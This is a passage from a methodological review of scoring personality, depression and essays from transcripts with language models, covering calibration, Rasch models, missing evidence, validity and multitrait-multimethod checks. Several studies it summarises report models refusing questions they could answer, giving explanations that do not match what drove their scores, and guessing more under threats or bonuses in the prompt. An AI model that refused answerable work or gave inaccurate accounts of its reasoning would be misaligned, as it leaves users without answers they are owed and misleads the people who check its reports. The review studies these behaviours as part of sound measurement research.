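Thirty anchors removed almost as much error as a hundred, and Sunkavalli concludes that 30 to 100 are enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Adjusting the spread helped a little more, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Matching percentiles did worse because it requires estimating more than a hundred essays allow. After calibration, the typical error was still around 160 points. Calibration can correct a model's general severity but not disagreements about particular essays.

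At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the most severe models, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After calibration with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. Total errors fell from 57 to 26 per cent, which is a large improvement but still far too many for an exam.

The results were similar for Lin's interviews. Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to set a new cut-off for each scorer, so that it flagged about the right share of people. The share of correct decisions rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and the chance that two scorers disagreed about a person fell from 40 to 20 per cent. With 80 participants, the disagreement was still 20 per cent. It remains because the scorers differ in whom they rate as more depressed, and a new cut-off doesn't change that ranking. Even when every scorer had to flag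 the same number of people, two scorers with good rankings differed on 18 per cent of participants.

The type of correction also matters. When Lin used linear regression to predict the questionnaire score from the model's score, two scorers disagreed even less, at 16 per cent, but the typical scorer identified only 42 per cent of the people who screened positive. When the correlation is weak, regression pulls predictions towards the average, so this kind of calibration can compress the scores again and few people reach the cut-off.

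Corrections also don't always carry over to new interviews. Lin applied the average gaps from the first set of interviews to 86 others from the same laboratory, in which the virtual interviewer ran by itself and software made the transcripts. The typical scorer flagged 51 per cent of these people without correction and 23 per cent with the old correction, while the true share was 34 per cent. Cut-offs that had been set to flag the right share came closer, at 37 per cent.

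For personality, the trusted scores could come from a questionnaire or from several trained raters, and the correction must be calculated separately for each trait. The anchors should come from the same kind of people and interview as the transcripts to be scored. After the first calibration, scoring the anchors again can help detect changes caused by model updates. In Sunkavalli's audit, rescoring the same 20 essays after each update detected four of the five version changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the other, a 19-point change in Claude Opus, took about 100 essays.

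### The many-facet Rasch model

Anchoring corrects one scorer at a time. When several models, or models and people, have scored overlapping sets of transcripts, a many-facet Rasch model can estimate everyone's severity at once. The version that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use can be written as

$$\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=e^{\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_i-\tau_k}$$

The left side is the odds that scorer $j$ gives person $n$ a score of $k$ rather than $k-1$ on item $i$. These odds rise with the person's trait level, $\theta_n$, and fall with the scorer's severity, $\alpha_j$, and the item's difficulty, $\delta_i$, which is how hard it is to get a high score on that item. The last term, $\tau_k$, is the difficulty of the step from $k-1$ to $k$.

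If one scorer's severity is 1 lower than another's, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are $e^1$ (about 2.7) times as large. The most and least severe models in Sunkavalli's audit were 2.72 apart on this scale, so their odds of giving the same essay the higher score differed by a factor of about 15.

Estimating $\theta_n$ separately from $\alpha_j$ means that a person who got a severe scorer isn't penalised for it. Including human raters in the model also gives the scale a reference point. Sachdeva and Boudol used ratings from 11,143 people who had answered ten questions about how hateful each social media comment was, then placed nine language models on the scale defined by those ratings. All nine rated the comments as more hateful than the median person did. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models noticeably less likely to choose answers that indicated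 more hate.

Fitting the model can also reveal that the points on a scale don't work as intended. The difficulty $\tau_k$ should increase with each step, because "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree". For the questions about dehumanising language, violence and genocide, these difficulties were out of order. The nine models still agreed well with each other on the violence question, so their agreement did not reveal the problem.

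The equation gives each scorer a single severity, so it can't correct a scorer that is lenient with introverts and severe with extraverts. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but more flexible model, the graded response model, which also estimates how sharply a scorer under a given prompt distinguishes between people. Even the graded response model has trouble with scorers that never use part of the scale. If a scorer gives only 3s, 4s and 5s, the data contain no information about what would make it give a 1 or a 2.

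Modelling severity also doesn't change the order in which a single scorer ranks people when it has scored all of them on the same items. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted one many-facet Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings by 17 small open models. After adjusting for severity in both, the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation was 0.69 when they kept only the larger models and the expert human raters.

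## What takes the place of a questionnaire's fixed items?

The many-facet Rasch model requires a difficulty for every item, and an open interview has no items. The topics depend on the speaker and the interviewer, and the language model bases its scores on whatever it treats as evidence in the transcript.

### What fixed items do

Fixed items make a score cover the whole trait. Extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy, so a good questionnaire asks about all three, and anyone can check the list for gaps. When a model returns 3.8 for extraversion after a free conversation, the score may be based on one story about a party or on a dozen from different parts of the person's life.

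Questionnaire items also give everyone the same opportunity to show the trait. Sylvara and colleagues used trait activation theory, which holds that a trait shows in behaviour only when the situation calls for it, to choose their interview questions. A question about colleagues, for example, gives people a reason to reveal how agreeable they are. The researchers combine this theory with the Realistic Accuracy Model, the psychologist David Funder's account of how one person judges another accurately. The person has to do something relevant to the trait where the judge can see it, and the judge has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A better language model can improve the last two steps, but it can't help if the interview never gave the person a reason to mention anything relevant.

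Once several hundred people have answered the same items, researchers can check the items. They can compute internal consistency and run a factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. If the extraversion items split into two unrelated groups, they don't measure one trait. Researchers can also find and drop items that work differently for one group of people. For example, if women agree with "I cry easily" much more often than men who have the same overall level of neuroticism, the item adds points for being a woman.

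When a model returns only one score per trait from free talk, researchers have no item scores to examine. If women score 0.3 points higher than men on neuroticism, researchers can't tell whether the women are more neurotic, talked about more worrying topics, or described the same worries in ways the model scores higher.

### A transcript that never touches on a trait

A skipped questionnaire item shows up as missing data, but a model asked for five trait scores usually gives all five even when the transcript has no evidence for some of them, and the scores it fills in depend on the model. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three current models short notes about job applicants that mentioned only their hobbies, and asked for a leadership rating from 1 to 10 based on the note alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave almost every applicant a 5 (mean 5.00), GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.70,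 and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost always gave the minimum (mean 1.08). Since the notes contained next to no evidence about leadership, the difference of about four points between Claude and Gemini comes from how each model scores when evidence is missing.

Interview studies show that language models tend to score a trait as low when the interviewee doesn't mention it. The Kent State questions about recent events gave people little reason to talk about their imagination. About 400 of the 518 interviewees gave themselves a 4 or 5 for "has an active imagination", but Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini and Llama each gave fewer than 100 people a 4 or 5.

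The symptom ratings of patients at risk of schizophrenia follow the same pattern, with totals that were too low in open interviews. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk for Schizophrenia* (Chen, Horga and Escola, 2025), the earlier version of that study, breaks the errors down by symptom. In the open interviews, the five least accurate ratings were for anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations, which clinicians mostly learn about by asking. The model rated all five too low.

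How a scorer handles missing evidence can affect the score more than what the person said. Suppose a prompt divides extraversion into six facets, each scored from 1 to 5. The transcript supports a 4 for warmth and a 5 for energy but contains nothing about the other four.

| What the scorer does with the four missing facets | Extraversion |
|---|---|
| Scores them 1, as absent | 2.2 |
| Scores them 3, the midpoint | 3.5 |
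| Leaves them out of the average | 4.5 |

What an interviewee doesn't mention can be evidence about a trait, so leaving gaps out of the scoring can lose information. Suppose half the interviewees are extraverts, and 60 per cent of extraverts and 30 per cent of introverts mention friends when asked about their weekend. A person who doesn't mention any then has a 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or 36 per cent, chance of being an extravert. If the question was about a problem at work, perhaps 5 per cent of extraverts and 3 per cent of introverts would mention friends, and not mentioning them would leave the chance at 49 per cent. How to treat a gap therefore depends on what the interviewer asked, which is a good reason to give the scorer the questions as well as the answers.

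### Letting the model decline

The obvious remedy is to let the model answer that the transcript doesn't provide the answer, but how the prompt offers this option makes a large difference. In *Depth and Autonomy*, Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025) asked GPT-5 for evidence of bicameralism (a legislature with two chambers) in a seventh-century letter of instructions to a governor of Egypt. Over 50 runs, the model listed an average of 7.4 pieces of evidence when asked for one to ten, and 5.3 when asked for zero to ten. When they also told the model it could reply "There is no evidence for that!", the averages fell to 0.2 and 0, respectively.

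Models can also decline to answer too readily. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports a test that repeated questions models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models were right about 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. If they knew the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessed the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, and $k$ is 0.32, so they had declined about a third of these questions unnecessarily.

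Pressure in the prompt can instead make a model guess more often. Wang and Song also asked the three models for each person's occupation, age and country when the text gave no clue to any of them, and allowed "cannot determine" as an answer. Claude and Gemini always declined. When the person shared a celebrity's name, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation in 17 per cent of cases. This rose to 26 per cent when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place on the project, and to 29 per cent when it promised a bonus for specific answers. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the problem.

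Few interviewees share a name with a celebrity, but a model also associates certain traits with groups such as firefighters or first-year students, and these associations could fill gaps in a transcript in the same way. Wang and Song didn't test that. A natural test would use a prompt that tells a trait scorer to be decisive.

### Clinicians who infer too much

Human judges also fill gaps. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 models with 108 clinicians on a list of 100 symptoms. In three psychiatric interviews, the same trained performer improvised a patient with depression, then one with mania, then one with schizophrenia. The clinicians, mostly doctors still training in psychiatry, watched the recordings, while the models read transcripts. Both groups marked each symptom as present,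 absent or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists watched the recordings and agreed on the reference answers.

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, matching the panel on 72 per cent of the symptoms, compared with 68 per cent for the average clinician. This slightly overstates the models' performance, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of model and prompt. Putting the official symptom definitions in the prompt helped these two models slightly but lowered the average across all ten from 63 to 61 per cent.

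Nine of the symptoms are things a clinician has to see, such as motor restlessness. GPT-5.1 marked these "not assessable" 63 per cent of the time, which is sensible for a reader of transcripts, whereas that was never the clinicians' most common answer. On the other symptoms, which a reader can judge from words, GPT-5.1 still used "not assessable" more, for 19.4 per cent of the ratings against 11.4 per cent for the clinicians' most common answers. (These figures are for GPT-5.1 alone, not for all ten models.)

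The errors across all 300 ratings show whether the caution was in the right places:

| Panel's answer | Wrong answer | GPT-5.1 | Clinicians' most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not assessable | Absent or present | 33 | 44 |
| Absent | Not assessable | 28 | 3 |
| Present | Not assessable | 9 | 2 |
| Absent | Present | 9 | 14 |
| Present | Absent | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | 84 | 69 |

The clinicians' typical mistake was to judge a symptom when the panel thought the interview gave no basis for judging it. When they were wrong about an absent symptom, they usually rated it as present. GPT-5.1 made fewer mistakes of the first kind but still made 33, and it declined to judge 37 symptoms that the panel could judge. Some of those 37 were visible signs, which transcripts don't record. Even so, the model's "not assessable" ratings are only a rough guide to where the evidence is missing.

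Three interviews by one performer can't show how often this happens with real patients. Personality traits are probably harder to handle than symptoms. A psychiatrist can say that nobody asked about hallucinations, but nearly every conversation contains something a scorer could count for or against conscientiousness, so the model has no clear point at which to decline to give a score.

### Questions written for another purpose

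If people reveal their traits whatever they talk about, the lack of fixed items matters less. Li (2026) tested this in a doctoral thesis at Auburn University, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, with 133 people who had talked to a chatbot about the kinds of work they like. Li used both language models and older prediction models to score the conversations for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence, then compared the scores with the participants' questionnaires.

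For personality and intellect, scores from vocational questions were about as reliable and valid as scores from purpose-written questions, and in some cases more valid. The older prediction models did not do as well on emotional intelligence with vocational questions, but the language models inferred it better from the same conversations. The full text is under embargo until 2031, so the size of the correlations isn't public.

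The result is reassuring if vocational questions bring out personality. They probably do, because people high in openness tend to like artistic work, and extraverts tend to like selling and leading. A more worrying possibility is that the model bases every trait score on one general impression of the speaker, such as that they are articulate and pleasant. These scores would correlate with questionnaire results whatever the interviewer asked, because people who describe themselves favourably on one trait tend to do so on others.

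A general impression should also make the trait scores hard to tell apart. Li found that the personality and intellect scores separated the traits about as well as scores from purpose-written questions, and that the language models did better than the prediction models. This counts against a general impression as the whole explanation. But with only 133 people, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval of 0.14 to 0.45, so results described as "comparable" could still differ considerably.

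*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that trait-specific writing prompts worked better than generic ones because they brought out more relevant material. The two results are compatible if a chat about work brings out plenty of such material and a generic writing prompt doesn't. A harder test would use a topic with almost no connection to personality, such as how to get to the nearest station. If the scores still matched the questionnaires, it would be hard to say what the model's scores were based on.

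### Filling in the items from the transcript

Researchers can bring back a questionnaire's fixed items by having the model answer them on the interviewee's behalf. In *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Interview Analysis*, Lodrant, Melinščak and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the same structured interviews with 25 adolescents aged 14 to 19. The adolescents had answered 13 open questions about themselves, other people, school and free time. Trained clinicians had rated each interview for identity diffusion, an unstable and incoherent sense of self. GPT-4o then scored the transcripts.

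| What the scorer did | Correlation with the clinicians |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o applied the clinicians' scoring guide to 15 items | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o answered a 12-item inventory of self-concept clarity for the interviewee | −0.82 |
| GPT-4o rated how positive each answer was | −0.82 |
| GPT-4o rated how positively each answer described the speaker | −0.81 |
| GPT-4o rated how positively each answer described other people | −0.57 |
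| A word list measured how negative the speaker's negative words were | −0.47 |

(The negative signs are as expected, because a clear or positive view of oneself goes with less identity diffusion.)

Applying the clinicians' own guide worked best, but the clinicians had rated the same interviews with that guide, which makes high agreement easy to get. Lodrant and colleagues also picked the 25 people to cover the full range of severity, which strengthens every correlation in the table. With so few people, a correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from 0.78 to 0.96, and one of −0.82 with a true value from −0.63 to −0.92, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

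The inventory did no better than a plain rating of how positive the answers were. GPT-4o's scores may mostly reflect how negatively the adolescents talked, so the first −0.82 alone doesn't show that the model measured the clarity of their self-concept.

Lin's depression study shows the same weakness on a larger scale. Each scorer rated the eight symptoms in separate prompts, and the ratings had high internal consistency, with a median of 0.91. But scorers with higher internal consistency did not rank people better (the correlation was 0.02). Lin suggests that a model can spread one overall impression across the eight symptoms, whether that impression is right or wrong. Agreement between differently worded versions of a prompt was a much better indicator of how well a scorer ranked people, with a correlation of 0.71.

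Summing item ratings didn't improve the ranking either. When the models answered with digits, the summed symptom ratings ranked people as well as a single rating of the total did, though the sums were higher in 8 of the 11 models. Rosenman and colleagues found smaller errors when they summed a model's item answers, but they used squared error, which also depends on the level of the scores, so a shift in level could explain their gain. At Kent State, the best of the ten inventory items correlated at only 0.27 with people's own answers.

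Scoring facets separately is a version of the same idea that takes less work. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) divides eight depression symptoms among four specialist scorers and adds up the results by a fixed rule. It describes the four groups as a practical choice rather than a validated structure. A list of facets lets a reader see what the prompt omits, such as intellectual curiosity. But every specialist reads the same interview, so if it covers only one facet, the other scores will rest on very little evidence.

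Watson and colleagues restored the statistical checks more fully. Every student wrote on the same thirteen tasks, so each model rating could serve as an item alongside the questionnaire's own. In 231 students whom they hadn't used to choose the items, the text-based items added as much information as up to 6.3 average questionnaire items. Scores that combined both kinds of item also explained more of the variation in a separate rating of suicidal intent. Different prompts worked best for different texts, and the researchers could only discover this by testing each prompt as an item. This method needs hundreds of people who all do the same tasks, so it doesn't work for free conversation.

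### Quoted evidence and stated reasons

Another substitute is to make the model quote the passage behind each score. *EDA* (2026), a system for assessing depression, prompts the model to collect quotations for each symptom before scoring. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not fill unsupported items or count duplicate evidence repeatedly" and says that boredom with one activity doesn't by itself establish a symptom. It also asks for explicit denials separately, so that "I sleep fine" isn't treated the same as never mentioning sleep. The prompt in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) grades the evidence, with 7 to 9 for a clear statement and 4 to 6 for an inference from context.

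Software can check that a quotation appears in the transcript, and a person can check whether it supports the score, but neither check shows that the quotation led the model to give that score. A model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, by continuing the text in a likely way. If it writes the score first, the explanation is a plausible justification for that score. If it writes the explanation first, the explanation can influence the score but may leave out other things that influenced it.

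Three of the studies above found problems with models' explanations. When Lodrant and colleagues reran the most extreme ratings and asked for a brief justification, many ratings moved towards the middle, so the justifications accompanied new scores instead of the ones they were meant to explain. Asking for reasons also had a benefit, as GPT-4o then correctly marked every answer that lacked a relevant reference as "not applicable". In the test with the "Unknown" option, the models attributed 95 to 100 per cent of their refusals to the questions, although they could answer many of those questions. When GPT-5.6 Luna read that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it wrongly wrote that the text identified her as an entertainer.

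A better test of whether a passage mattered is to delete it and score the transcript again. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, did this with a model they had trained on older adults' life stories. The model weights each passage, and the researchers removed the most heavily weighted one from two high-scoring transcripts per trait. One agreeableness score fell by 80 per cent, but the openness scores fell by only 6 and 14 per cent. One neuroticism score rose by 5 per cent because the deleted passage was about getting over a loss. Researchers can run the same test on any scorer, including a zero-shot one, by deleting the passages it quotes. They should also delete random passages of the same length for comparison, because removing any text may change a score a little.

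### Required questions and interviews led by a model

Quoting and itemising come after the interview, when it is too late to ask about anything the person left out. An interviewer with a list of required topics can make sure that each trait comes up at least once. In the earlier version of the schizophrenia-risk study, Chen and colleagues found that the model was more accurate with semi-structured interviews than with open ones for symptoms that patients have to report themselves. The kind of interview made no difference for symptoms that a clinician observes, such as unusual movements. One would expect this pattern if the questions, and not some other feature of the interviews, caused the gain in accuracy.

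Follow-up questions, or probes, are harder to standardise. The human interviewers whose data Sylvara and colleagues reused were not allowed to rephrase a question, explain it or ask for more, so that every candidate had the same interview. A candidate who gave a vague answer therefore left less evidence to rate. Correlations between the interviewers' ratings and the candidates' self-reports ranged from 0.18 for agreeableness to 0.45 for extraversion.

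A language model can ask the follow-up questions itself. In the chatbot study by Matšenas and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash conducted the twenty conversations, four on each trait. The opening questions did not name the trait and were about specific recent behaviour, because people describe an idealised version of themselves when asked what they would do. In one conversation on conscientiousness, the model began by asking the person to name an important task from that week and say how it had turned out. Each question came with instructions for the model on how far to explore and when to stop, and the conversation ended when the model judged it had heard enough or the person had sent ten messages.

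This design provides much of what fixed items do, because each trait gets four chances to come up and vague answers get a follow-up. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 with the questionnaire are higher than those of the human interviewers above. But the comparison involves 33 people, a different questionnaire and a different kind of conversation, so we can't tell whether the follow-up questions caused the difference. Randomly assigning people to interviews with or without follow-ups would test this.

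Adaptive questions also bring back the problem of people getting unequal opportunities to show a trait. Computerised adaptive tests choose each question based on earlier answers, but their makers have estimated the difficulty of every question in advance, so someone who gets harder questions isn't at a disadvantage. A follow-up that a model invents during the conversation has no known difficulty. "What went wrong?" will lead almost anyone to express some worry, while "How did you manage that?" invites people to describe how well they coped.

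The interviewing model may choose its follow-up questions based on its first impression of the person. Suppose someone mentions early on that they slept badly, and the model asks about stress. The transcript will then contain a lot about stress, and the scorer will rate the person as anxious. Using a separate model as the scorer doesn't help, because it has only the conversation those questions produced. Rescoring the transcript doesn't reveal the problem either. As with any variation between interviews, researchers would have to interview the same people again to detect it. Matšenas and colleagues name repeat interviews as the next step for their method.

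A compromise is to fix the opening questions and a short list of neutral probes, such as "Can you give me an example?", and let the model decide only when to use them. Every interviewee then hears nearly the same words. Researchers could also test the opening questions as Watson and colleagues tested their writing tasks, by scoring each answer separately and checking which questions carry information about the trait and whether any question works differently for one group.

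## What does a correlation with an established inventory show?

Most researchers test whether an interview score measures a trait by comparing it with an inventory score. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about how much this comparison proves, because nobody can observe a trait like conscientiousness directly and an inventory is itself only an attempt to measure it.

### Validity without a perfect standard

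An employer can check a test that predicts sales against actual sales, but a psychologist measuring anxiety has no such figure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging tests of attributes like anxiety by a whole set of predictions. They called the postulated attribute a construct, and the laws that tie it to other constructs and to observable behaviour its "nomological network".

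Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. They then suppose that it also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career plans. A test of ambition shouldn't show this pattern, so the test more likely measures anxiety.

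When two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in the older test, the newer one or the construct. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. It proved more consistent than touch and fit other regularities, such as stable melting points, so people no longer use touch to correct it. A transcript score could likewise overtake an inventory if it had more regular relations with behaviour. Inventories are also less settled than their use as a standard suggests. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers ever followed Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

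*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter condition, that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose a scorer has learned that firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, and gives every firefighter a 4 and every student a 3. Its scores correlate with the inventory, but by this definition they don't measure conscientiousness, because a careless firefighter gets the same 4 as a careful one.

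A third view ties validity to how people use a score. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none", and Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* counts the social consequences of using scores as part of it. Michael Kane turned this approach into a procedure in which the researcher lists the claims that lead from a score to a decision, then looks for evidence for each. For a scorer used in hiring, the claims might be that the interview brings out conscientiousness, that the scorer reads it correctly, that another interview would give a similar score, and that conscientious people do the job better. A correlation with an inventory is evidence for the first two claims and almost none for the last.

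### Correcting for noise in both measures

Random error in either measure lowers their correlation. Psychologists have a standard correction:

$$\rho=\frac{r}{\sqrt{R_S\,R_Q}}$$

Here $r$ is the observed correlation, $R_S$ is the reliability of the scorer, $R_Q$ is the reliability of the questionnaire, and $\rho$ is the estimated correlation without random error. The formula also implies that even a scorer that measured people's true scores perfectly would correlate with the questionnaire at only $\sqrt{R_Q}$.

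In the Kent State sample, Zhu and colleagues calculated the BFI-10's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, which ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. If alpha is the right reliability, the ceiling is about 0.65 for openness and 0.83 for conscientiousness. The table applies the full correction to four of the group's results for conscientiousness, assuming that the scorer's reliability is 0.80:

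| Scorer | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, zero-shot | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Regression on embeddings | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, run 2 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

The zero-shot results remain modest after correction. (The July 2025 preprint from Zhu and colleagues gives a maximum of 0.27, which the same calculation would raise to 0.36. But that figure is for the single statement "tends to be lazy", which is less reliable than the two-statement scale, so the right correction would be somewhat larger.)

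The last row is suspicious. If it is right, then apart from noise, a model reading an interview about stress ranks people by conscientiousness almost exactly as they rank themselves. Even if the fine-tuned scorer had no random error, the corrected figure would be 0.86. This adds to the earlier doubts about the fine-tuned results.

The corrected values also depend on which reliability the researcher chooses. Alpha understates the reliability of a scale like the BFI-10, whose two statements per trait deliberately cover different parts of the trait. For openness, the statements are "has few artistic interests" and "has an active imagination". Someone can have a lively imagination and no interest in art, and give the same two answers every year, but alpha counts that stable difference as error. Replacing the statement about art with a second one about imagination would raise alpha while measuring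 less of openness, which is why Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency can lower validity. If repeated testing showed that the openness scale had a reliability of 0.75, its ceiling would be 0.87 instead of 0.65, and measurement error could explain less of a low correlation.

The corrected correlation also depends on which reliability is used for the scorer. In the earlier invented example, a score had a reliability of 0.93 across reruns but 0.56 across new interviews, models and wordings. Using these values, the observed correlation of 0.25 is corrected to 0.31 and 0.40 respectively. The second is the right one for estimating how a person's usual way of talking relates to their self-rating. Neither measures how accurate the score from one interview is, so an employer with a single transcript per applicant has to use the uncorrected correlation.

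The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. The Kent State participants filled in the inventory in the same session as the interview, so a temporary low mood could have affected both. Shared error of this kind raises the observed correlation, and the correction enlarges it further.

Measurement noise can't explain the correlations near zero, because correcting for it means dividing them by 0.6 or 0.8, which leaves them close to zero. GPT-5 mini's correlation for neuroticism was −0.03, with a 95 per cent interval reaching about 0.06. Correcting for the lowest alpha in the data raises that upper limit only to 0.10. Either the scorer missed what the interviews contained, the interviews contained little about the trait, or something went wrong in the data.

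### "As good as a friend's judgement"

Ringwald and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between the models' scores and people's self-ratings. This nearly matches the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by informants (friends, relatives or clinicians), so they conclude that the models' scores agreed with people's self-views as well as informants' judgements do.

Similar correlations with self-report don't show that the model judges a person as well as a friend does. If the model correlates 0.42 with self-report and a friend 0.44, the correlation between the model and the friend could be anywhere from −0.63 to 1.00. The two might agree with different parts of the self-report.

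A friend also has a source of information that the model lacks. The friend has watched the person lose their temper, while the model has only the person's own account of the day. Someone who thinks of himself as patient will tend to describe the day that way and to tick "patient" on a questionnaire, whatever his wife would say. Write $T$ for the real trait, $V$ for the part of a person's self-image that differs from it, and small letters for random error:

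$$Q = T + V + q \qquad F = T + f \qquad S = \tfrac{1}{2}T + V + s$$

Suppose a person's self-report is $Q = T + V + q$, a friend's rating of them is $F = T + f$, and a model's score is $S = 0.5T + V + s$. Here $T$ is the real trait, $V$ is the person's self-image, and $q$, $f$ and $s are errors. If all these parts are independent, with variances of 1 for $T$, 0.5 for $V$, 0.5 for $q$, 1.5 for $f$ and 1.75 for $s$, then the friend's rating and the model's score both correlate with the self-report at 0.45. But the friend's rating correlates with the real trait at 0.63, and the model's score at only 0.32.

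The numbers are invented, and the true balance could favour the model, since people sometimes tell a diary things they hide from friends. We can't distinguish the two cases by measuring agreement with self-report.

The comparison in the diary study is also uneven. The 0.42 comes from a statistical model that estimates each person's usual level and removes much of the day-to-day noise, so it is already partly corrected for unreliability, while reviews of informant ratings usually average correlations between ordinary observed scores. The 0.42 also averages six language models over about fifteen days, whereas an informant typically fills in one form once. A fair test would collect ratings from friends of the same participants and check whether the friends or the language models better predict something that neither the friend nor the participant reported, such as missed appointments.

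### Comparing traits across methods

A scorer's ratings can correlate with an inventory on every trait and still fail to distinguish the traits from one another. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits correlate less than measures of the same trait do. Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods.

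Here is an invented example for conscientiousness and agreeableness. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Inventory: conscientiousness | Inventory: agreeableness | Model: conscientiousness | Model: agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory: conscientiousness | (0.85) | | | |
| Inventory: agreeableness | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Model: conscientiousness | **0.45** | 0.47 | (0.93) | |
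| Model: agreeableness | 0.41 | **0.44** | 0.80 | (0.91) |

If a paper reported only the two bold figures, 0.45 and 0.44, its results would look successful, because they meet Campbell and Fiske's first requirement that convergent correlations be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.

Their next requirement is that each bold figure should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. The figure for conscientiousness doesn't, because the model's conscientiousness score correlates more strongly with the inventory's agreeableness score (0.47) than with its conscientiousness score (0.45). A measure should also correlate more strongly with another method's measure of the same trait than with its own method's measure of a different trait, but the model's two scores correlate with each other at 0.80, far above 0.45. Finally, the traits should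 be related in the same way under every method, but the correlation between them is 0.30 in the inventory and 0.80 in the model's scores.

The average of the model's conscientiousness and agreeableness scores correlates 0.45 with the inventory's conscientiousness score and 0.48 with its agreeableness score, so one overall number does as well as two separate ones. The model's scores give almost no information about whether an applicant is more conscientious than agreeable, because the difference between them correlates only 0.01 with the difference between the inventory's two scores.

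Real measures often fail this way. Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16, while the classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Similar requirements are still in use, and Marsh et al. extend them to latent correlations, which adjust for measurement error. The adjustment matters here because a noisy inventory scale lowers the correlations in its row of the table and can make a good scorer look as if it fails to distinguish traits.

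Results from the transcript studies are mixed. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports some discriminant validity for scores of written answers. In the diaries, the models' score for each domain correlated most strongly with the daily questionnaire's score for the same domain, which is good evidence that the models detected more than general distress.

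When Ringwald and colleagues compared the diary scores with the general inventory from the start of the study, several of the strongest correlations were between different domains. They attribute this to the methods, because the participants' own daily questionnaires had the same problem. The models' scores also correlated more strongly with clinicians' ratings of negative affectivity than with their ratings of the matching domain. For disinhibition, the correlations were 0.50 with negative affectivity and 0.32 with disinhibition. For antagonism, they were 0.36 with negative affectivity and below 0.15 with antagonism. A clinician who took a high antagonism score as a sign of hostility would often be misinterpreting a patient's distress.

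In the chatbot experiment, Matšenas and colleagues grouped scores that ranked the 33 participants similarly. Most chat scores grouped with the inventory score for the same trait, but the chat score for conscientiousness grouped with extraversion. The published correlation of 0.42 between the two measures of conscientiousness does not show this.

Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on a continuum. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Agreement between two language models that score the same transcript is close to the reliability end. Agreement between a model and an expert who read the same transcript is a little closer to the validity end. A model's scores and a self-report come from more different methods, but both depend on the person's own account. Matšenas and colleagues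 made their two methods more similar by having everyone finish the twenty conversations before the inventory. Participants had just described how they handle tasks and mistakes, and may have answered the inventory with those stories in mind.

### How much of a rating is in the text

Part of the gap between a model's score and a self-report may come from information that the text doesn't contain. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) studied this in *The signal is the ceiling*, using about 10,000 baseball fans who rated their experience at a game from 0 to 10 and also wrote about it. GPT models then estimated each rating from the text alone. The researchers work for Dimension Labs, the company whose platform they used for the scoring.

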